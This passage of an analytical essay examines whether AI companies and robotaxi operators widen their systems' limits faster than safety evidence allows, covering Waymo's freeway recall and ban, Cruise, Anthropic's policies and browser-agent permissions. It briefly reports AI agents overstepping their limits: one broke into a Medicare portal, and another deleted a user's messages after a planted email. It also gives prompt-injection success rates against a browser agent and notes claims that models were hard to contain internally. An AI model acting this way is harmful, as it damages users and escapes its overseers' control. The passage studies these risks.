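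In the model of Trager and colleagues, safety improvements always reduce risk for companies that already operate at the highest performance they can practically reach, because these companies cannot use the improvements to raise performance further. A mine whose driverless trucks already cover every haul road is in a similar position, since better software reduces accidents but does not produce more ore. Taxi companies and makers of general-purpose agents are far from their limits.

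### When markets reward caution

Safety can also attract customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, describes when this works. Buyers have to know how safe a product is and prefer the safer one, and the company has to care about its reputation over a long enough period. Liability law and regulation can make up for some of the market's failures.

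Askell and colleagues argue that all of these incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and its developer may overestimate it. Many of the people the model harms are not customers, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. Drug companies also gain from being early to market, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

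Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the others correspond to the four outcomes in the payoff table. Companies are more likely to hold back if they do well when both hold back (a payoff of $100 million each in the table), they do badly when both widen ($80 million each), a company loses little by holding back alone (a payoff of $55 million), and it gains little by widening alone (a payoff of $125 million). Askell and colleagues accept that being first may not be valuable in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. If so, the $125 million is too high and the dilemma may disappear.

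The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about competition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that races to the bottom have been common, citing steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Those races ended when regulation forced companies to bear the costs of poor safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI, sector by sector. They also expect companies to widen a system's scope in stages, testing it on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

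Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed conservatively and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They believe that safety helped cause these differences in success.

Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo could afford to be patient because Google's parent company was funding it. According to the essay, it was too early to tell how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt the company. Cruise is better evidence, but a regulator revoked its licence, and only after things had gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would not see this as a problem, because they rely on regulators as well as customers, but it means their argument gives little support to limits that only the operator enforces.

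The example also shows that a careless company can suffer more than its careful rival. The payoff table instead assumes that both lose $15 million when one widens its scope. If the company that widened bore the whole $30 million, its gain would shrink from $25 million to $10 million, and that gain would disappear if enough riders also switched to the rival.

Market discipline requires people to know who caused a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition did not make social media safe, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular company's algorithm. When a driverless taxi hits someone, the operator is easy to identify because its name is on the car. Some agent failures are equally easy to trace, such as when an agent deletes its owner's files. But OpenAI's own security team took almost eight weeks to document that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal,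 and customers can hardly punish a failure that nobody has noticed. Market discipline is therefore likely to work better for driverless taxis than for software agents.

### One company's limits in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped one self-imposed limit and refused to drop another. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as the company's models passed certain capability thresholds, and committed to pausing if the safeguards could not keep up. The revised policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision.

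Anthropic says the revision reflects its current understanding of AI and of how to mitigate catastrophic risk, and calls the policy voluntary. Its share prospectus, made public on 26 October, gives a better idea of how it thinks about rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

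A company in A's position in the payoff table would reason the same way. It would prefer joint restraint, but restraining itself alone would leave it with $55 million. Nolan reports that the prospectus also warns that the technology Anthropic sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company evidently did not think that admitting the danger obliged it to stop alone.

In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

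The restriction gave defenders about two months to find and repair flaws before a model of this class went on general sale. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the evidence justified the June release. Anthropic added a safeguard when it widened access, which is better than just removing the limit, but the company itself decided when the safeguard was good enough.

Restricting a model to trustworthy users makes deliberate misuse less likely, and expert users may catch more of the model's mistakes. But this does not limit the surroundings in which the model works. A security company could use Mythos Preview on hundreds of clients' networks, each with its own old software and odd configurations. The model still encounters as much novelty as its users' work contains, so the restriction does little to ensure premise 1, that the system behaves acceptably inside its limits.

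### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic kept a limit for military customers. It had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

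That month, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic has challenged this in court, with mixed results so far.

The refusal lost Anthropic more than the Pentagon's own business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The prospectus warns of significant harm to the company's reputation however the litigation ends, and says that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protections. Anthropic could afford these losses, though. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in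 three months, but considers that growth disappointing for the company and blames mainly a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'.

So a company can keep a limit that costs it money, even when a powerful customer demands its removal. Askell and colleagues pointed out that people at AI companies care about more than profit, and this may be an example. But the two limits also put different amounts of business at risk. Prohibiting two military uses lost Anthropic some customers but did not limit how fast it could develop its next model, whereas a pause would have let competitors overtake it in everything it sells.

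The dispute also complicates the view that governments will push companies towards caution, because here the government penalised a company for keeping a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so the dispute does not refute their argument, but civilian contractors also had to decide whether to drop the product.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating a much tighter limit on access. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on the 24th in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes three options under discussion: keep future frontier models for internal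 use, sell narrower products with limited external access, or stop training stronger models.

Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it and reduces the number of places where it can fail, but a failure inside the company can still be serious. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model in internal use could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Anthropic also told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

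An internal-only policy would give up the revenue from selling the model without ending the race. The developer could still use the model to build the next one, and rivals would find it harder to see how far ahead the developer was. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. Selling narrower products would preserve some revenue and is closer to the substitution claim, because customers would get a restricted system while the developer worked on the full system's judgment. Yet some sources said that the strongest models were hard or even impossible to contain during internal testing, in which case premise 2 would fail.

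### A limit that binds everyone

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. The legislation would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

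Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. They may be right about some of the effects, since the same outside testing would burden a small company more. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for a common rule even if it had no wish to exclude newcomers, because a rule that binds its rivals removes its reason to widen its systems' scope before they do. A company can have both motives, so Amodei's support for a common rule is little evidence of whether the rule is good.

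Six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on 29 September. According to Gan, it provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. In Gan's example, which starts with a 75% risk of catastrophe, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk to about 54%. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes into research lowers it to about 4%. If only one lab follows that rule, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

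## Driverless taxis and the freeway

In California, Waymo needs the state's permission to carry passengers without a human driver, and needs it again whenever it wants to expand its territory. Premise 4 holds that limits widen no faster than the evidence of safety, and Waymo tests this more fully than a company whose limits nobody else enforces. The case also favours the premise, because Waymo publishes its crash record and spent years testing on freeways before it sold a ride on one. Even so, it had to take its passenger service off the freeways twice in 2026.

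### Permission to drive and permission to charge

Waymo began in 2009 as a research project at Google. Its first passengers lived in Phoenix suburbs such as Chandler, which have wide streets and dry weather, and it opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. By November 2026 the company was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) cites a spokesperson's figure of over half a million trips a week, about half of Waymo's goal.

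Waymo usually opens its service in a new city to employees first, then to people on a waiting list, and then to everyone. In Dallas and Houston, it served people on the waiting lists for about six months before opening to anyone with the app in August 2026.

In California, two agencies have to agree before Waymo can sell rides in a new area. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may operate there, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may collect fares. The commission's latest approval letter, by Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, gives the dates of each step:

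| Area | DMV approval | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

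The expansion of 21 November 2025 was by far the biggest. Until then, Waymo could operate in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News. The new area reaches Sacramento in the north and San Diego in the south. Waymo received permission to charge fares there almost nine months later, though it did not apply for the first ten weeks.

The DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk within their stated operational design domain (ODD), and Waymo must apply again before driving in a larger area. The commission's staff review a passenger safety plan, which includes how riders find the right car and reach a human for help, and how the company keeps unaccompanied children out.

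San Diego's public transport agency objected to the latest enlargement because it feared that stalled taxis would block its buses and trolley tracks. It cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic lights went dark across the city and so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once that some stood in the road waiting for an answer. The commission's staff asked Waymo for more information about such disruptions, but ruled that the objection was outside their remit because the DMV regulates safe operation on the road and questions of local control belong in a separate rulemaking. The long wait for the second approval produced little new evidence about how the cars drive.

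For about 20 months, Waymo's own limits were tighter than the state's. The approvals of early 2024 allowed paid driverless trips on freeways in the approved areas, at up to 65 miles per hour, but Waymo did not offer them to the public until November 2025. It began driverless freeway trips with its employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and extended these to the Bay Area and Los Angeles over the following year or so. Up to this point, its record fits premise 4 well.

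### Thirteen cars in the spring

Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts now wonder why freeways seem to be the hardest roads for driverless taxis to handle. Freeways were expected to be easy because they have no crossings and hardly any pedestrians, and all traffic on a carriageway travels in the same direction. A likely reason for the difficulty is that surprises are rare but dangerous. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second, so it has little time to work out what a row of cones means. There may also be no shoulder where it can reach a minimal risk condition. Hans and Walter counted roadworks, which also put people on foot next to fast traffic, among the major difficulties for driverless trucks on highways.

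Waymo's cars began entering such roadworks in the spring of 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's recall filing with NHTSA, describes one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a construction zone. The authorities had planned these closures, so an up-to-date map could in principle have kept the cars out. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, the same day that a flood caught one of its cars in San Antonio. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

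On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car might, for example, have entered a closed lane to avoid a truck. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reprints an account by a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" during a ride in which the car went through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police.

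The committee restricted freeway driving the next day. Two days later, Waymo confirmed a pause in several markets and told Fox Business that it expected to resume the routes soon (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation.

The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff do more when a car entered one. It started installing the update on 16 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

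Waymo resumed public freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The Bay Area and Los Angeles were to follow within days. According to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo resumed service across its entire area, "including areas with construction", though it could have avoided freeway stretches with roadworks for a few more months. On 4 August it announced that it would soon start driverless testing on freeways in Dallas, the last step before offering freeway rides to the public there.

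### The state closes the freeways

Another incident occurred on 5 November, fourteen weeks after public rides resumed, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police cars hold back traffic so that crews can work on the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

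The traffic break shows how a developer can fix one kind of failure and leave a similar one unfixed. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break has moving police cars and often no cones. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this limit explains what happened on Interstate 280.

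On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway, in an order made public six days later. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), the department said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present. The department told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of 18 May, so the earlier measures had not solved the problem.

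Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. But it also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It kept operating on city streets in all its markets, and it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

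Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problem before its cars can return to freeways. The department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date for a decision. On 30 November, Planetizen described the cars as still off the freeways.

Until Waymo satisfies the state, it now has to sell rides that are as slow as they were before freeway service, and at higher prices. Inquisitr, citing The Verge, reports that customers will pay more because the local routes are longer, and that Waymo rides already cost more on average than trips with human Uber or Lyft drivers.

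### A record from other roads

Waymo's trouble on freeways coincided with a very good record on city streets. Waymo calculates that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

To calculate its own injury crash rate, Waymo says it counts every crash that it must report to the federal regulator and in which anyone alleges an injury, whoever was at fault. The rate is 0.67 per million miles. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the places where it operates. It scales the human rate up because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because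 busy districts have more crashes per mile. The resulting human rate is 3.77 per million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers, a difference of 841.

The adjustment for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison does not fully account for time of day, and the figure for human drivers includes those who were drunk or tired. Including them is reasonable for judging whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo cars prevents injuries, but Waymo's advantage over careful, sober drivers would be smaller.

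Waymo has a clear interest in showing that its cars are safe, but its researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and the insurers' institute has run its own check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 in the same places and years. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as the company's own figure.

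The gap between Waymo's overall crash rate and the human rate varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. A company entering a new city can't assume it will get the average result.

None of this covers freeways. Waymo excludes them from the human benchmark and says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Even if Waymo included them, the 82% reduction would be a poor measure of freeway safety, because an average mostly reflects the conditions in which a fleet has driven most. Suppose that 1% of Waymo's miles were on freeways and its injury crash rate there was five times as high as on other roads. Its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, and the reduction against the same human benchmark would fall only from 82% to about 81.5%.

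Evidence about serious crashes on a new type of road also takes a long time to collect. If human drivers had one serious freeway crash every ten million miles (an invented figure), a company's cars would have to drive about 30 million freeway miles without one before the company could be 95% confident that their serious crash rate was lower. If they had even one, they would need more miles than that.

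Crash statistics also miss the kind of failure that led to the ban. The incursions that Waymo and the DMV have described in detail involved 16 cars (six in April, seven in May and three in November), and none hit anyone. But 16 harmless incursions are weak evidence that incursions are safe. If each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a collision, there would still be no collisions about 19% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because the seven cars in May were in the same region on the same day and so are not seven independent trials. California's regulator acted on near misses, which is probably the only way to act in time to prevent a rare accident that could kill a road worker.

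The case against acting so readily is stronger for city streets than for freeways with roadworks. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, said in July that people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles. Smart Cities Dive reported that he warned against overreacting to "a single viral video". This is persuasive for city streets, where a ban would probably cause injuries by sending riders back to human drivers. Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. But both arguments depend on the cars already being safer in the conditions concerned, which nobody has shown for freeways with roadworks. The state's finding also rested on repeated incursions over six months, not only on the video.

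Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator but not their mileage, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. According to the institute, Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that discloses its mileage voluntarily. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers the present system too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously, and the researchers say they can't keep reading every crash narrative as the fleets grow.

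### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, expanded its service less cautiously than Waymo and lost its driverless taxi business. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that stalled driverless cars were obstructing fire engines. A week after the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

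On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it made her injuries worse because the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

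The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown it footage that ended before the dragging; Cruise disputed this. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations across the country. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, and Waymo was the only company left with a deployment permit.

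The August expansion was only loosely linked to the October crash. Cruise was already running driverless cars in the city, and the crash happened on an ordinary street. The commission's decision mainly let Cruise sell more rides there, which created more chances for something to go wrong but did not add a new kind of road. Premise 1 failed because the car did not behave acceptably inside its limits, and Cruise's lack of candour then made that failure fatal to the business. A regulator can tie a company's operating scope to the evidence only if the company hands that evidence over.

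### Tesla's announcements and its service

Tesla has announced far more expansion than it has carried out. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The service started in June 2025, with a small number of cars in part of Austin, a select group of riders and an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor each trip. A month later Musk told investors that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators approved.

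At the end of 2025, Tesla's service covered parts of two metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee sat in the driver's seat because Tesla had no California permit to carry the public without a human driver. In Austin, employees moved from the passenger seat to the driver's seat when a trip used a freeway. In January 2026, Tesla began to offer some rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

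Musk's statements make Tesla the clearest example of ambition running ahead of evidence, but its taxi service was fairly cautious in 2025. Tesla put a person at the wheel on freeways, which later caused Waymo so much trouble. California's permits explain part of this restraint. Texas had much lighter rules at the time, so Tesla's choice to keep monitors in Austin probably reflected the state of its software and its fear of a bad accident. Commercial pressure can lead a company to make many promises without widening its service. That pressure is well documented at Tesla, where the pay award that shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

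### Whether the limits moved too fast

The dates show how quickly somebody reduced the scope each time a failure became known:

| Failure | First restriction | Imposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April 2026 | On or after 20 April | Waymo |
| Waymo in the Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | 19 May, one day later | Waymo |
| Waymo in the Bay Area, 5 and 6 November 2026 | 11 November, six days after the first incident | The DMV |
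| Cruise in San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | 24 October, 22 days later | The DMV |

Waymo reacted faster than the regulator, as one would expect, because it has the data from its own cars and can change their permitted routes remotely. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying that the restriction in May was voluntary and that it informed state and federal regulators. The failures, such as driving through cones, were also hard to hide because they happened on public roads, where passengers, police officers and drivers with cameras saw them.

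Premise 4 calls for reducing the scope quickly and then waiting long enough before widening it again, and Waymo's July decision looks weak on the second requirement. Its filing gives dates for incursions on three days in the roughly six months between the start of public freeway service and 18 May, or about one such day every two months. Its cars drove on the freeways with the new software for about five weeks, from 25 June to 29 July, before public rides resumed. Even if the update had changed nothing, a fleet driving as much as before would have had a better than even chance of going five weeks without an incursion. Waymo presumably also relied on simulation and track tests, which can present a car with hundreds of construction zones in a day, but those tests had not prevented the failures in the spring and did not predict the ones in November.

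Waymo's original decision to open the freeways is easier to defend. The company first ran driverless trips with employees for almost two years, then started with three markets. The testing arguably should have included more roadworks, though that is clearer now than it was in 2025. The stronger criticism is that after 13 cars had entered construction zones, Waymo resumed driving in areas with construction as soon as it believed it had a fix.

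Waymo has clear commercial reasons to expand its freeway service. In its Dallas announcement, the company said it wants to use freeways there to reach the airport efficiently. It has set a public target for weekly rides, and it added Miami and Austin to its freeway markets within a year of the first three. These facts do not show that commercial pressure shortened the testing in June and July, since engineers who sincerely believed the update worked would have chosen much the same dates. Nothing public from inside Waymo shows it either.

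There is more evidence of commercial pressure at Cruise. The company had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue in 2025, which it could reach only by multiplying its fleet. The law firm it hired to review the crash criticised its leadership for poor judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but blamed the company's handling of the authorities more than any decision to put growth ahead of safety.

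Waymo's incentives may have changed since the ban. In July it could weigh the cost of more testing against the revenue from freeway trips and decide for itself. Now the DMV will decide when driverless service can return to California's freeways, and a third round of incursions would make the department harder to persuade. Waymo therefore loses less from a few more months of testing than from another failed repair.

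## General-purpose agents and the loosening of permissions

Waymo needs a regulator's agreement before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, but someone using an AI agent on their computer can widen its operating scope by clicking "don't ask again". Premise 4, that limits widen no faster than the evidence of safety, therefore depends on customers as well as the company. Most customers have little evidence of safety except how the agent has behaved for them so far.

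The company still chooses the default settings, and it can forbid some actions whatever the customer wants. The defaults and the prohibitions have both changed a good deal since January 2025, when OpenAI released one of its first agents.

### Selling an agent without a task list

A general-purpose agent accepts vague instructions and can take on tasks that its makers never listed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products of this kind as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task independently, break a broad goal into steps, make changes on a computer and adapt to new tasks. The index left out agents for a single field, such as legal analysis, but included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it can do general work by writing and running code.

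OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, looked at web pages, clicked and typed, so it could use an ordinary website without a special connection to it. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists example tasks such as filling out forms, ordering groceries and creating memes. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) found the demonstrations unimpressive because people could already do everything in them easily without an agent.

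The criticism was fair, but a demonstration can only include a few tasks that everyone recognises. Suppose a landlord spends four hours a month copying meter readings into a spreadsheet, chasing late rent and renewing parking permits on a council website. No software company would build a product for that combination, but a general-purpose agent might do all of it. Tight limits on the agent would remove much of what this customer is paying for.

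### OpenAI's browser agents

OpenAI launched Operator with fairly tight limits. Only US subscribers to its Pro plan could use it. The agent handed control of the browser to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and asked for approval before it submitted an order or sent an email. On email and financial sites, the user had to supervise it closely. OpenAI had also trained it to decline to make bank transactions or high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application.

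Six months later, OpenAI folded Operator into a broader product called ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the new agent could also run programs, read from connected apps such as Gmail, and repeat a task every week. It was also available to subscribers on cheaper plans. The agent still needed permission to make purchases and supervision to send emails, and it would not make bank transfers. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and users raised the overall risk, and said it would keep adjusting the required oversight to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

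In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a "cloud browser", an agent that works on a remote computer, and this one began with tighter limits. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent works only on public pages and stops if a site requires a password or payment. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that the sign-in restriction ended on 25 August.

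| | Signing in to websites | Buying things |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | User takes over to sign in | User enters payment details and approves the order |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | User takes over to sign in | Agent asks first |
| Cloud browser, July 2026 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Cloud browser, November 2026 | User fills in a secure form, and the agent stays signed in | Agent asks first |

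The change in August was less sudden than it looks, because OpenAI was partly restoring an old feature. ChatGPT agent had let people sign in to websites a year earlier, and its browser kept cookies between sessions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI also added an automatic check for deceptive sign-in pages. Its help page describes the check but gives no test results, so customers cannot tell from the page how strong the evidence for the change was.

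Supervision has loosened more clearly. In January 2025, an Operator user had to watch the agent work on an email site. By November 2026, OpenAI was suggesting that customers use the cloud browser to reconcile invoices and update their accounting software, and the browser can keep working after they close the computer. By default, it asks before opening each new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT judge whether an address is safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. Under all of these settings, the user must still confirm a booking or payment.

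OpenAI also put an agent in its web browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* states that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or reach other apps on the computer. In July 2026, MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* reported that the company was closing Atlas and moving some of the browser's features to its desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends that extension for sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or a company's internal tools.

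Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas were all launched and discontinued in under two years. This makes it hard to widen an agent's scope in stages, because each stage is supposed to supply evidence for the next. A taxi company can compare this year's crashes with last year's on the same streets, but by the time an agent's developer has a year of data, it may have replaced the model, the tools and the product itself.

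### Anthropic's Chrome agent

Anthropic released a browser agent, an extension for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* called browser agents inevitable and said the safety work was urgent because others were already emerging. In the company's tests, attackers who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic wanted to bring these figures much closer to zero before making the agent more widely available.

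In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the programmer Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. But two days earlier he had predicted that the whole idea of such a browser extension was "fatally flawed" and could not be built safely.

Access still widened quickly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show it expanding to 10,000 users on 16 September, to all Max subscribers on 24 November, and to all paying subscribers on 18 December, less than four months after launch. From November, users could also schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out without asking again.

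Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now reports an attack success rate below 0.08% in internal tests that combine techniques known to be effective. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 11.2% because the tests were different. It is also for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it does not show how safe the extension was when all paying customers got it in December. Anthropic still warns that the risk is not zero and that new kinds of attack may succeed.

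Anthropic has loosened some limits on the extension and tightened others. It blocked financial sites at launch, but the agent can now open them with the user's permission. Adult and pirated content remains off limits. The side panel where most people would use the agent starts in a mode that approves actions automatically unless an automated check flags them, and users can choose to skip that check. The agent originally asked before buying something, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now prohibits purchases under every setting. It also prohibits creating accounts, trading investments and permanently deleting files or emails. In an early test, a malicious email had led the agent to delete a user's messages, and a ban on permanent deletion limits the damage from such a mistake.

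Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or handle medical information, and it holds users responsible for everything the agent does for them. This resembles Level 2 driving, except that a Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the agent can run a task every day on a schedule, and its user may be doing something else at the time.

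### How experienced users supervise an agent

Customers also change the limits themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, which then asked for approval of each action by default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

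Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

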